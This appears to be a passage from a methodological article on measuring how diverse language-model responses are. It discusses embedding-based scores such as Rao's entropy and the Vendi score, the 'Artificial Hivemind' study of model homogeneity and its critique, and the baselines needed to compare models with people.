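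Both halves of the check are necessary, because a score that rated every pair as identical would pass the first and one that rated every pair as different would pass the second. *Sentence Smith* (2025) shows how an instrument can handle paraphrases and still be unreliable. "The snake bites the tiger" means the same as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", but it shares more words with "The tiger bites the snake". *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found a similar problem with numbers. The embeddings of physical measurements depend heavily on how similar the characters look, so the embedding of one metre is not reliably closer to that of 105 centimetres than to that of 15 kilometres.

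The test responses should be as long as the real ones. *PTEB* (2025), a test of embedding models on paraphrases, observed that a single synonym can have a disproportionate effect in short sentences. An embedding model could therefore pass the test on paragraphs but fail it on one-line responses, such as uses for a brick.

### Where form is part of the content

Tevet and Berant point out that it is easy to vary form without varying content but almost impossible to vary content without varying form. A new idea needs new words. Even a fixed frame does not fully isolate content, because "Time is a thief" and "Time is a river" both liken time to something else. The second column of the table should therefore be close, but not necessarily equal, to the third.

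It can also be unclear whether a feature is content or form. Tevet and Berant treat the mood of a reply as content and its register as form, so "How are you?" and "Sup bro?" differ only in form. Someone studying how chatbots treat people might reasonably count register as content. Raters also found the distinction difficult. When Tevet and Berant asked them to judge the diversity of form alone, their ratings of the replies still correlated at 0.56 with whether the content was diverse.

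In jokes and poems, the wording is part of what a reader values. "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" depends on two meanings of "flies", and a paraphrase that explained both would no longer be a joke. If two poems both say that autumn makes the poet sad, someone asking for poems would still want to read both. In these cases, a paraphrase ought to change the diversity score, and reducing each response to its idea would discard most of the differences between them.

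For such prompts, researchers should decide which features count as content before collecting responses, and report separate diversity scores for the original texts and the ideas. If models score lower than people only on the original texts, the models have converged in expression, which matters much more in a collection of poems than in a list of uses for a brick.

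## Turning pairwise similarities into one score

A set of 50 responses has 1,225 pairwise similarities. To compare two populations, an investigator has to reduce each population's similarities to one number. Two reasonable ways of doing this can give different results about which population is more diverse.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Scores can disagree because diversity has three components, as van Dam explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019):

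- Variety is the number of different ideas.
- Balance is how evenly the responses divide among those ideas.
- Disparity is how much the ideas differ from one another.

In the brick example, the models' answers have low variety, because they contain only two ideas, and poor balance, because four of the five are bed warmers. Their disparity is high, because a bed warmer has little in common with red paint. If five people instead suggested a doorstop, a bookend, a paperweight, a weight for cabbage and a weight for a tarpaulin, their answers would have more variety and perfect balance but low disparity, because all five use the brick to hold something in place.

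Diversity increases with variety, balance and disparity, but nothing determines how much extra variety should make up for a lack of disparity. *Diversity and interdisciplinarity* (Leydesdorff, 2018) proposes measuring the three separately on scales from 0 to 1, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, for balance. This avoids the problem, but it requires a list of ideas, which embeddings alone do not provide.

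### Average distance

If d(i,j) is the distance between responses i and j in a set of n responses, then

mean pairwise distance = [sum of d(i,j) over all pairs] / [n(n − 1)/2]

Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, averages over all n² combinations instead, including each response paired with itself:

Q = [sum of d(i,j) over all i and j] / n²

The self-pairs add n distances of 0, so Q is slightly lower than the mean pairwise distance. For cosine distance, Q converts to the mean similarity between different responses as follows:

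mean similarity = 1 − Q × n/(n − 1)

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 15 models to each of 12 requests for a metaphor. The average Q within a model was 0.191, which is equivalent to a mean similarity of 1 − 0.191 × 50/49 = 0.805.

Q also works with labelled ideas. If different ideas are at distance 1, Q is the chance that two random draws from the set, with replacement, give different ideas. For the models' brick answers, Q is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and for the people's it is 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.80.

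Doshi and Hauser's score is the cosine between a response and the centre (the average embedding) of all the others. It is usually higher than the mean pairwise similarity, because averaging many responses cancels much of what makes each one different. In a large set of length-1 embeddings, the average similarity to the centre is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise similarity. Dong and Yakura's score of 0.559 for their all-English Claude personas therefore corresponds to a pairwise similarity of only about 0.31. Using distance from the centre, Dong and Yakura found these personas 75% as diverse as people working alone, but the figure would be roughly 83% using pairwise distance.

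### Two sets with the same average

Suppose one set of uses for a brick contains "doorstop" twice and "bed warmer" twice, with a similarity of 1 between identical answers and 0 between different ones. Another set contains four different ways of using a brick as a weight, with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair. In the first set, two of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the mean similarity is 1/3, the same as in the second set.

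| Score | Two-idea set | Four-idea set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average similarity to the centre of the others | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Effective rank | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The averages are equal because the four-idea set's lower disparity exactly offsets its greater variety. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a score that depends on the whole pattern of similarities as well as their average. An investigator calculates it in three steps:

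1. Write the similarities in an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n.
2. Have a program find the table's n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1. Each is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of n perpendicular directions.
3. Calculate Vendi score = exp(−[λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ]), counting any term with λ = 0 as 0.

The two-idea set has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, with one nonzero eigenvalue for each idea. Its score is exp(ln 2) = 2. The four-idea set has an eigenvalue of 0.5 for what all the answers share and an eigenvalue of 1/6 for each of the three directions in which they differ. Its score is exp(0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln 6) = √12, or about 3.46.

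The Vendi score is an effective number, so a set of m equally common, unrelated ideas scores m. Going from four such ideas to eight doubles the score, while Rao's entropy, which is an average distance, rises only from 0.75 to 0.875. Friedman and Dieng see this flattening as a major weakness of average distances.

### Reading a Vendi score for text

With real embeddings, the Vendi score rarely equals the number of different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.70, rather than 0, between different ideas for the same prompt. If 50 responses all gave different ideas and every pair had a similarity of 0.70, the largest eigenvalue would be 0.706, the other 49 would be 0.006 each, and the score would be about 5.8. If the 50 responses were instead paraphrases of one idea, with a similarity of 0.90 between every pair, the score would be 2.0, the same as for two unrelated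 ideas each repeated word for word.

The Vendi score is sensitive to paraphrases because it reflects variation within groups. In *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025) simulated five groups of virus sequences and added mutations within each group while holding the average distance between groups constant. The Vendi score rose steadily, whereas the mean pairwise difference rose only weakly and noisily. This sensitivity is useful for tracking mutations, but in a set of responses, the variation within a group may be only rewording.

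Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, add a setting called the order, q, which controls how much rare items count:

Vendi score of order q = (λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Lower orders give rare items more weight, and at infinite order the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The two-idea set scores 2 at every order. The four-idea set's score falls from 3.46 at order 1 to 3 at order 2 and 2 at infinite order, where the two sets' scores are equal again.

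Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images. Those orders would be risky for text, because paraphrasing creates many small eigenvalues. The 50 paraphrases score 50 at order 0, 2.0 at order 1 and 1.2 at order 2. An investigator who wants to measure content should probably use order 1 or 2 and report which one.

The Vendi score also requires a table with no negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarities always satisfy this requirement, but same-or-different judgments may not. If a classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the eigenvalues are 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. The score uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue, which is undefined for a negative number. The investigator would first have to sort the responses into consistent groups.

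### Effective rank

Effective rank applies the same entropy formula to the variation that remains after subtracting the set's average embedding. Each λ is now one direction's share of that variation. The two-idea set varies only along the line between its ideas, so its effective rank is 1, and the four-idea set varies equally in three directions, so its effective rank is 3.

Effective rank depends on how the variation is divided among directions, not on how large it is, so a set of near-duplicates that differ in many tiny ways can have a high effective rank. For example, of the 12 topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, metaphors about time had the least within-model variation by Rao's entropy but the second-highest effective rank.

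The same change can look small or large depending on the score, so a percentage increase in "diversity" means little unless the paper names the score. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Rao's entropy for the pooled responses rose by 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443, while effective rank rose by 175%, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of labelled ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that was not statistically significant. The new prompt clearly changed the embeddings, but there is little evidence that it produced more ideas.

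### Entropy over labelled ideas or clusters

If a person, a model or a clustering program has sorted the responses into ideas, the investigator can calculate an effective number directly from each idea's share, p:

effective number of ideas = exp(−[p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ])

The models' brick answers have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives exp(0.50) = 1.65, compared with 5 for the people's answers. The order works as it does for the Vendi score. Order 0 counts the ideas (2 for the models), order 2 gives 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47, and infinite order gives 1 divided by the most common idea's share, or 1.25. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that when the ideas are completely unrelated and all responses to the same idea are identical, the eigenvalues equal the shares, so the Vendi score gives the same values.

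These scores reflect variety and balance but not disparity. "Doorstop" and "bookend" count as two ideas, just as "doorstop" and "red paint" do. The scores also depend on how finely the labels divide the responses. Nielsen and colleagues measured the diversity of coronavirus samples over time using two established systems for classifying variants, and the choice of system changed both the level of diversity and its trend. For responses, it is safest to fix the labelling rules before seeing which population scores higher, then repeat the calculation with broader and narrower labels.

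Some responses contain several ideas, so the investigator has to decide whether to calculate each idea's share of responses or its share of mentions. Shares of mentions add up to 1, as the formula requires, but one model that answers with long lists can then supply most of the rare ideas. It helps to repeat the calculation using only responses that give a single idea.

### What pairwise similarities leave out

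Van Dam shows that two sets can have identical pairwise similarities and still differ in diversity. Suppose three answers to a history question each make three claims, and any two answers have one claim in common. If it is the same claim every time, the answers contain seven different claims. If each pair shares a different claim, they contain only six. In both cases, every pair shares one claim out of five, so Rao's entropy is 0.53 and the Vendi score is also the same. But the effective number of claims is 6.24 in the first case and 5.67 in the second. For long factual answers, pooling the claims and counting them is therefore better than any score built from pairwise similarities.

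In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) set out three requirements for a diversity score: increasing any distance between items should raise the score, a duplicate should always add less than a new item would, and tiny changes in distance should never make the score jump. They found that no existing score meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to calculate to be practical.

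In one example, 16 points are placed in a square with sides of 1. Their average distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner, while spreading them over the square gives only 0.71. An investigator who selected prompts or settings to maximise average distance could end up with a few extreme answers repeated many times.

In the example for the Vendi score, moving one of three points on a circle further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The example depends on a cosine well below 0, because the score treats arrows that point in opposite directions as varying along the same line. Two answers to the same prompt rarely have a cosine that low, so this fault matters less for response sets than the piling-up problem does.

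### Variation within models, among models and in the whole pool

When several models each give several responses, Rao's entropy for the whole pool splits into two parts:

Q(pool) = Q(within models) + Q(among models)

Q(within) is the average of the models' individual Q scores. Q(among) is the average squared distance between each model's average embedding and the pool's average embedding. The equation is exact if every embedding has length 1 and every model contributes the same number of responses.

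If one model always answers "bed warmer" and another always answers "bookend", the within-model part of Q is 0 and the among-model part is 0.5, so Q for the pooled responses is 0.5. When there are few responses per model, chance differences between the models' averages inflate the among-model part.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' 12 topics, Q averaged 0.191 within models and 0.341 for the pool, which leaves 0.150 among models, or 44% of the total. These figures imply an average similarity of about 0.65 between two responses from different models, compared with 0.805 for two from the same model. Switching models therefore added noticeably more variety than asking the same model again. Their charts show an among-model score of 0.184 instead, because they first rescaled each model's average embedding to length 1. After this rescaling, the within-model and among-model scores no longer add up to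 the pool's total.

This split shows whether users could get more variety by combining models, and reporting only the pool's score would hide it. The split can't be calculated for people who answer only once, which is another reason to collect a second answer from some of them.

With labelled ideas, the parts multiply instead. Van Dam gives the rule for effective numbers of order 1:

effective number in the pool = effective number within models × effective number of distinct models

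Suppose two models each use four ideas equally often and have two of them in common. The pool has effectively 5.66 ideas and each model has 4, so there are effectively 5.66/4 = 1.41 distinct models. There would be 2 if they shared no ideas and 1 if they shared all four. Effective rank has no such additive or multiplicative rule.

### EmbDivBench, a test of 21 scores

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how well 21 scores respond to variety, balance and disparity. They grouped the scores into four families:

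| Family | What the scores use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Pairwise distances directly | Mean pairwise distance |
| Geometry | The space the embeddings occupy | Distance from the centre |
| Distribution | How the embeddings spread over directions or regions | Vendi score |
| Graph | A network with a link between every two items, as long as their distance | Graph entropy |

Their benchmark, EmbDivBench, consists of datasets of 10,000 items. In each series of five datasets, one component increases while the other two stay fixed, and a good score should put the five in the right order. Half of the benchmark uses simulated points in clusters. The other half uses sentences from Wikipedia, with topics in place of ideas:

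- For variety, the number of topics rises from 10 to 50.
- For balance, the sentences go from one topic having half of them to all 50 topics having equal numbers.
- For disparity, 50 topics come from between 10 and 50 broader subject areas.

Su and colleagues repeated each series five times and averaged the rank correlations between the scores and the correct order. On simulated data, six scores, including mean pairwise distance, reached at least 0.9 on every component and varied little between repeats. No score reached 0.9 on every component with Wikipedia sentences. Graph entropy did best on these, with an average correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. The average for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on simulated data. Disparity was the hardest component to detect on both kinds of data.

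Graph entropy measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread. For each response, the investigator divides its distance to every other response by the total of those distances, calculates the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies:

f(i,j) = d(i,j) / [sum of response i's distances]

graph entropy = −[sum of f(i,j) ln f(i,j) over all i and j]

In the two-idea set, each response's distances are 0, 1 and 1, so its shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and its entropy is ln 2. The total is 4 ln 2 = 2.77. In the four-idea set, each response's shares are all 1/3 and the total is 4 ln 3 = 4.39. Graph entropy, like the Vendi score, therefore gives the two sets different scores.

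But dividing by the total removes the overall level of distance. Four near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.99 between every pair also have shares of 1/3, so they score 4.39 too. Graph entropy could rate a population that always paraphrases one idea as highly as one with four unrelated ideas. EmbDivBench would not detect this problem, because it changes how topics group together and never moves all the items closer together. In a comparison of people and models, the overall level of similarity is usually the main question, so graph entropy should not be the only score.

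Su and colleagues' advice against using mean pairwise distance at all seems too strong for response sets. Their datasets have 10,000 items, while a typical response set has between ten and a few hundred, all answering the same prompt. The benchmark also checks only the order of scores, not the size of the differences. If items within a topic were identical and all topics equally far apart, going from 10 topics to 50 would raise graph entropy by less than 1%. A difference that small may be reliable with 10,000 items but indistinguishable from noise with 50.

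The results also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance tracked variety and balance poorly with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but reasonably well with a larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Switching to the larger model lowered graph entropy's correlation with disparity from 0.80 to 0.50. For disparity, Su and colleagues recommend the total length of the shortest network that connects every item, because it performed more consistently across embedding models. This length is 1 for the two-idea set and 2 for the four-idea set, and it falls when all the distances shrink.

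### Which score to report

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How different are two typical answers? | Mean pairwise distance |
| How many ideas turn up in a fixed number of answers? | Number of labelled ideas |
| How many ideas are in common use? | Effective number of labelled ideas |
| How varied are the answers if nobody has labelled the ideas? | Vendi score, beside mean pairwise distance |
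| Does the variety come from each model or from differences between models? | Rao's entropy, split into its two parts |
| Do the answers differ in a few ways or in many? | Effective rank, beside Rao's entropy |
| Does one idea dominate? | Share of the commonest idea |

Investigators should report the share of the most common idea alongside whichever main score they use. An effective number of about 2 can mean that two ideas are equally common, or that 87% of responses give one idea and 13 other ideas have 1% each (an effective number of 2.05). In the first case, a reader is equally likely to get either idea. In the second, most readers will get the same idea, but the model can produce others, so a different prompt may be enough to bring them out.

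Average similarity is even more ambiguous. Three large response sets could all have a mean similarity of 0.80:

- Every response gives the same idea in loosely different words, and every pair has a similarity of 0.80.
- About 71% of responses give one idea and each of the rest gives a different one. Half the pairs then share an idea, with a similarity of 0.95, and the other half have a similarity of 0.65.
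- Every response gives a different idea in the same format, and every pair has a similarity of 0.80.

The commonest idea's share is 100% in the first set, 71% in the second and close to 0 in the third.

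## Choosing a baseline for the score

To interpret a mean similarity score, an investigator needs a baseline, which is the similarity to expect if the claimed effect were absent. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a language, and they are usually similar in length and tone, all of which raises the cosine similarity even when the ideas differ. A mean similarity of 0.80 therefore does not show on its own that a population's answers are unusually alike.

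Jiang and colleagues list some pairs of model responses with their scores, and four of these pairs show that a cosine is hard to interpret on its own.

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the Nissan R390, a racing car | A rally car with a 2.6-litre engine | A Le Mans car with a 3.5-litre engine | 0.855 |
| The same | A touring car with a 3.0-litre engine | A Le Mans car with a 3.5-litre engine | 0.803 |
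| Metaphor involving time | A river with no bridges | A river carrying moments like fallen leaves | 0.689 |
| The same | A river carrying moments like drifting leaves | A tapestry | 0.663 |

A threshold of 0.8 would count the contradictory descriptions of the car as alike and the two river metaphors as different.

The expected similarity also depends on how many reasonable answers a prompt allows. If it allows only two or three, many pairs of responses will match, whether people or models write them. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers each of 100 Infinity-Chat prompts allowed, 35% of the judgments were "more than 20" and 19% were "fewer than 3".

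### The Artificial Hivemind paper

The best-known claim that models give similar answers to open-ended prompts comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. The paper draws on more than 70 models and focuses on 25. Each model answered each of 100 prompts 50 times at temperature 1.0, choosing every word from the most likely candidates that together held 90% of the probability.

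For each model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over the 1,225 pairs of responses. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases for the 25 main models, but in only about 70% for the full list, because many small models gave more varied responses. Alibaba's Qwen-Max averaged above 0.8 on 92 of the 100 prompts, while a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters did so on 20. The study did not measure quality, so some of the small models' variety may be bad writing.

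The 79% is the share of average similarities above the threshold, not the share of individual pairs above it. For example, three responses with pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75 have an average of 0.82, which is above the threshold even though two of the three pairs are below it.

The paper's best-known example is a plot of 1,250 responses to "Write a metaphor involving time", 50 from each of the 25 models. Jiang and colleagues described the responses as forming two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

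They also took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt from the same kind of pool and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about eight. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 could come from one model, so they read eight as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the opposite extreme, a random draw of 50 from the 1,250 responses, would include about 22 models on average. Such a draw misses any given model with probability 0.125, which gives 25 × (1 − 0.125) = 21.9. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied people who each answered 50 times.

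The original paper's only baseline for the similarity scores was the similarity between responses to different prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. The study collected no human answers to the prompts.

### A stricter baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results using responses that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models. They first reproduced the original baseline. One pair in that baseline puts a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any person or model that answers the question asked will score above a baseline built from such pairs.

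They proposed comparing responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Such pairs share everything the prompt imposes, so their similarity estimates how much of the score comes from the prompt. Schaeffer's team identified different ideas in two ways:

1. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the responses by their embeddings, and two responses counted as different ideas if they fell in different clusters.
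2. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses each and assigned every response one core idea. Two responses counted as different if their ideas did.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Almost none |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.723 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 20% |

The clustering method is partly circular, because it uses the same embeddings to separate ideas and to measure how similar they are. This could make the baseline too low or too high. Clustering groups neighbouring responses, so pairs from different clusters tend to be far apart, which lowers the baseline. But it can also split one idea into several clusters, such as short and long river metaphors, which raises it. The program also gave unusable clusters for 34 of the 50 prompts, and for these Schaeffer and colleagues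 used another method that always makes five clusters. When they used three or eight clusters instead, the median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728.

The labels avoid the circularity because the labelling model saw only the text. But nothing determines how broad an idea should be, and narrower labels tend to raise the baseline. The two medians are still close enough that circularity probably has little effect on them. The shares above 0.8 differ more, perhaps partly because the two methods covered different numbers of prompts.

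Some of the original effect remains against either baseline. At a temperature of 2.0, 61% of pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share among pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times the share among pairs with different labelled ideas. A set in which no two responses shared an idea could therefore still produce roughly a third to a half of the reported 61%.

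These ratios are rough. The 61% figure is for repeated responses from a single model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so only about one random pair in 43 comes from the same model. Wording differs consistently between models, so some of the remaining effect may be due to style rather than repeated ideas. A fairer test would take both kinds of pair from the same models in the same proportions.

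Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well cosine similarity separates pairs within one prompt that share a labelled idea from pairs that do not. A random pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a random pair that does not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### When the stricter baseline is too strict

The different-idea pairs came from models, so the baseline includes any style that models share. Suppose that, on some prompt, responses with different ideas had an average similarity of 0.55 between two people and 0.70 between two models. The models would really be more alike by 0.15, but a score measured from a baseline of 0.70 would not count that difference. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that style adds almost nothing when the topics differ, based on a median similarity between responses to different prompts of 0.111 within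 a model and 0.109 between models. Only human answers could show whether style matters more when the topic is the same.

No single threshold suits every prompt. With clusters, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, and it exceeded 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts. It is better to set a threshold for each prompt, for example at the value that only 5% of its pairs of responses with different ideas exceed. A hundred labelled responses give up to 4,950 such pairs for estimating that value.

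### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the two-cluster claim by having Claude Fable 5 label what each response compares time to. They included the original responses and their own 750, from 15 mostly newer models. A response could contain several comparisons, so the shares of responses can add up to more than 100%. They calculated the effective number from each comparison's share of all mentions.

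| Responses | River | Weaving | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newer models, all 750 responses | 80.5% | 13.6% | 6.23 |
| 15 newer models, 617 responses with one metaphor | 85.1% | 3.9% | 1.86 |
| 43 original models, all 2,150 responses | 90.2% | 3.3% | 7.11 |

In the second row, river has 85.1% of the responses, pickpocket 5.2%, weaver 3.9%, sculptor 3.6% and everything else 2.3%. Counting everything else as one idea gives an entropy of 0.62 and an effective number of exp(0.62) = 1.86.

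The larger numbers in the other rows come mostly from responses that offer a list. Only five of the 15 newer models ever answered with a list, and three of Google's did so more than 80% of the time. In the original data, one model that wrote long brainstorming lists supplied 37% of all mentions, though it gave only 50 of the 2,150 responses. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

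The labels contradict the claim of two clusters, since weaving is rare and not even the second most common comparison. But the models' responses still show little variety. Two equally common metaphors would have an effective number of 2, so the responses that each use one metaphor are slightly more concentrated than the original description implied. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute the concentration.

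Their geometric evidence is weaker. The original plot shows only two dimensions, which hold 18% of the variation in the shared responses, so it could easily hide other groups. Three clustering methods all found more than two clusters in the full embeddings. But when the team cut the original data to 750 responses, the size of their own dataset, two of the three methods found one to three clusters. The labels are better evidence because metaphors can be counted directly from them.

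Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any data and labelled 100 responses to each, twice. The most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time, 72% about change and 63% about the Internet, but between 23% and 42% for each of the other nine topics. Investigators should choose prompts in advance and report results for all of them, because a single striking prompt can be an extreme case.

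### What rewording the prompt changes

Models' responses to paraphrases of a prompt are almost as similar as their responses to a single wording. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and collected 20 responses to each version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to an original prompt and responses to its paraphrases.

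Asking for something unusual has more effect. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the plain request for a metaphor with five alternatives:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor;
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés;
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain;
- an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery;
- an instruction to think of what most language models would write and then do something else.

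All five increased the average variety within each model and in the pooled responses. Length does not explain the gains, because the poet prompt had the largest effect and produced responses about 26% shorter than those from the plain request.

The evidence that changing the prompt produces more ideas is mixed. The team labelled the ideas in responses to the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid the usual answer. Among responses that fitted a labelled idea, the share giving the most common one fell from 48% with the plain prompt to about 35% with either of the others, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least ten of a topic's 100 responses, so the growing share of unclassified responses might contain many rare new ideas or only odd wording.

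Rewording also did little to make the models differ from one another. The spread among the models' average responses, each rescaled to length 1, was measured by Rao's entropy. It fell by 3% to 12% under four of the five alternative wordings and rose by 4% under the other. A user who asks for originality can therefore expect more variety from one model, but should not expect switching models to add more variety than it did before.

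These results bear on a disagreement about how to make responses more diverse. In the original paper, a sampling method meant to increase diversity left most of the similarity in place, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about prompts, and that nobody had shown that this method increases diversity. Their rewording results support the first point, but do not show that changing prompts is a sufficient remedy, because the team did not check the quality of the reworded responses.

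### The October 2026 revision

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their paper on 6 October 2026, about a week after the critique. In it, they acknowledge that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline, describe the metaphor plot in terms of visually prominent regions, and make a weaker claim about training. The critique is not in the revision's reference list, so it is unclear whether the revision is a response to it. They keep the main conclusion that models repeat themselves and one another, and still refer to a river and weaver dichotomy in their discussion of limitations.

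Much of that conclusion still holds despite the critique. The 15 newer models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor prompts, so Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the original measurement with other models and found no sign that newer ones had solved the problem. One metaphor dominates the responses about time in both sets of models. But the effect looks smaller after the critique, because much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Neither paper measured whether people's answers would have been more varied.

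### Repeated responses of one model

An investigator can test whether different models give different answers by comparing the similarity between models with the similarity among each model's own responses. In Jiang and colleagues' results, responses from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.882 to each other, and those from DeepSeek-V3 had 0.863. The average between the two models was 0.814, so switching from one to the other lowers the similarity by only 0.05 to 0.07. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses averaged 0.887 with each other and 0.751 with GPT-4o's, so switching between those two models lowers the similarity about twice as much.

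This baseline depends on how consistent each model is with itself. Two models with a similarity of 0.70 to each other look distinct if each has a similarity of 0.90 with itself, but interchangeable if each has 0.70. Any report of a normalised between-model score therefore needs to include the within-model scores. Because the comparison involves only models, it cannot be used to tell whether their answers are more or less alike than people's.

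### Random halves of a human sample

Two samples of people never give exactly the same answers, so a difference between people and models means little until one knows how much two human samples differ. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, estimated this by splitting a human sample in half. Their data came from 846 word analogies with the last word missing, such as "beggar is to poverty as child is to ___". For each analogy, they made three calculations:

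1. They averaged the embeddings of all the human answers, and did the same for each of six models, which had answered 40 times each.
2. They divided the human answers into random halves and calculated the cosine between the halves' averages, repeating this 1,000 times.
3. They calculated the cosine between the human average and each model's average.

The two halves of the human group had an average similarity of 0.898. The models' similarity to people ranged from 0.781 for Google's Gemma-3-27B to 0.825 for GPT-5-mini, so every model was less similar to people than the two halves were to each other.

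The baseline is probably too low, which makes the finding stronger. There were about 31 human answers per analogy, so each half had only 15 or 16, and small samples have noisy averages. A standard correction estimates the similarity r between samples of twice the size:

corrected r = 2r / (1 + r) = (2 × 0.898) / 1.898 = 0.95

The correction is approximate here, but about 0.95 is a fairer comparison for the models' scores, because those used all the human answers.

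Comparing average embeddings shows where two populations' answers are centered, but not how varied they are. If half of one population's answers have the embedding (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). Another population, whose answers all have the embedding (0.71, 0.71), has an average in the same direction. The cosine between the two averages is therefore 1, even though only the first population's answers vary.

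To make a baseline for diversity, an investigator can repeatedly split the human responses at random into two halves and record the difference in mean pairwise distance between the halves. If that difference stays below 0.03 in 95% of the splits, a gap of 0.10 between people and models is larger than sampling people would normally produce. Both halves come from the same pool of participants, though, so the baseline does not cover differences between groups such as students and retired people.

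The counts in Liu and colleagues' data are more direct evidence about variety. People gave 26,265 answers with 9,136 distinct completions. The models gave almost eight times as many answers (203,040) but only 5,943 distinct completions. Some of the extra human variety came from many uncommon, weak answers, which led raters to generally prefer the models' answers. That preference disappeared when the comparison used only the most frequent answers.

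### A matched human pool

Only human answers to the same prompts can support the claim that models' answers are more alike than people's. Models that repeat the river metaphor may have lost the variety of human writing, or they may be reproducing a human habit, since the metaphor is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. A rate of 85% among models would be no more concentrated than human answers if 85% of people also chose a river, but it would be a considerable narrowing if only 30% did.

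The same applies to word-for-word repetition. The original paper reported that two models sometimes gave identical responses. This may not be strong evidence of convergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues note that people asked to complete "as busy as a ___" would often give identical answers too.

They tried to collect a small set of human answers to three prompts from paid online participants, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, and they did not report the results.

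People and models should get the same instructions and length limit, and the two sets of responses should be the same size. Responses from 50 people should be compared with 50 responses from one model, or with one response from each of 50 models, depending on the claim. Labelling the ideas in both sets and comparing the share of responses with the most common idea reduces the effect of differences in form. Calculating the similarity between responses with different ideas, separately for people and for models, also helps, because a higher figure for models would indicate a shared style.

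| Baseline | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to unrelated prompts | Responses are on topic, and the embedding model gives unrelated texts low scores | Almost any sensible answers pass |
| Different ideas on the same prompt | The population repeats ideas more than the prompt alone explains | Treats a style shared by all the responses as normal |
| Repeated responses of one model | Switching models adds variety, or adds little | Depends on how consistent each model is |
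| Random halves of the human sample | Models differ from people more than two samples of those people do | Comparing averages does not measure variety |
| Matched human pool | Models' answers are more alike than people's | Expensive, and participants may use chatbots |

The first baseline takes almost no effort to run and is still useful as a check on the embedding model. An investigator with only model responses can add the second and third baselines, and can then report that models repeat ideas or resemble one another, but should not draw conclusions about people.

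## Testing whether two populations differ

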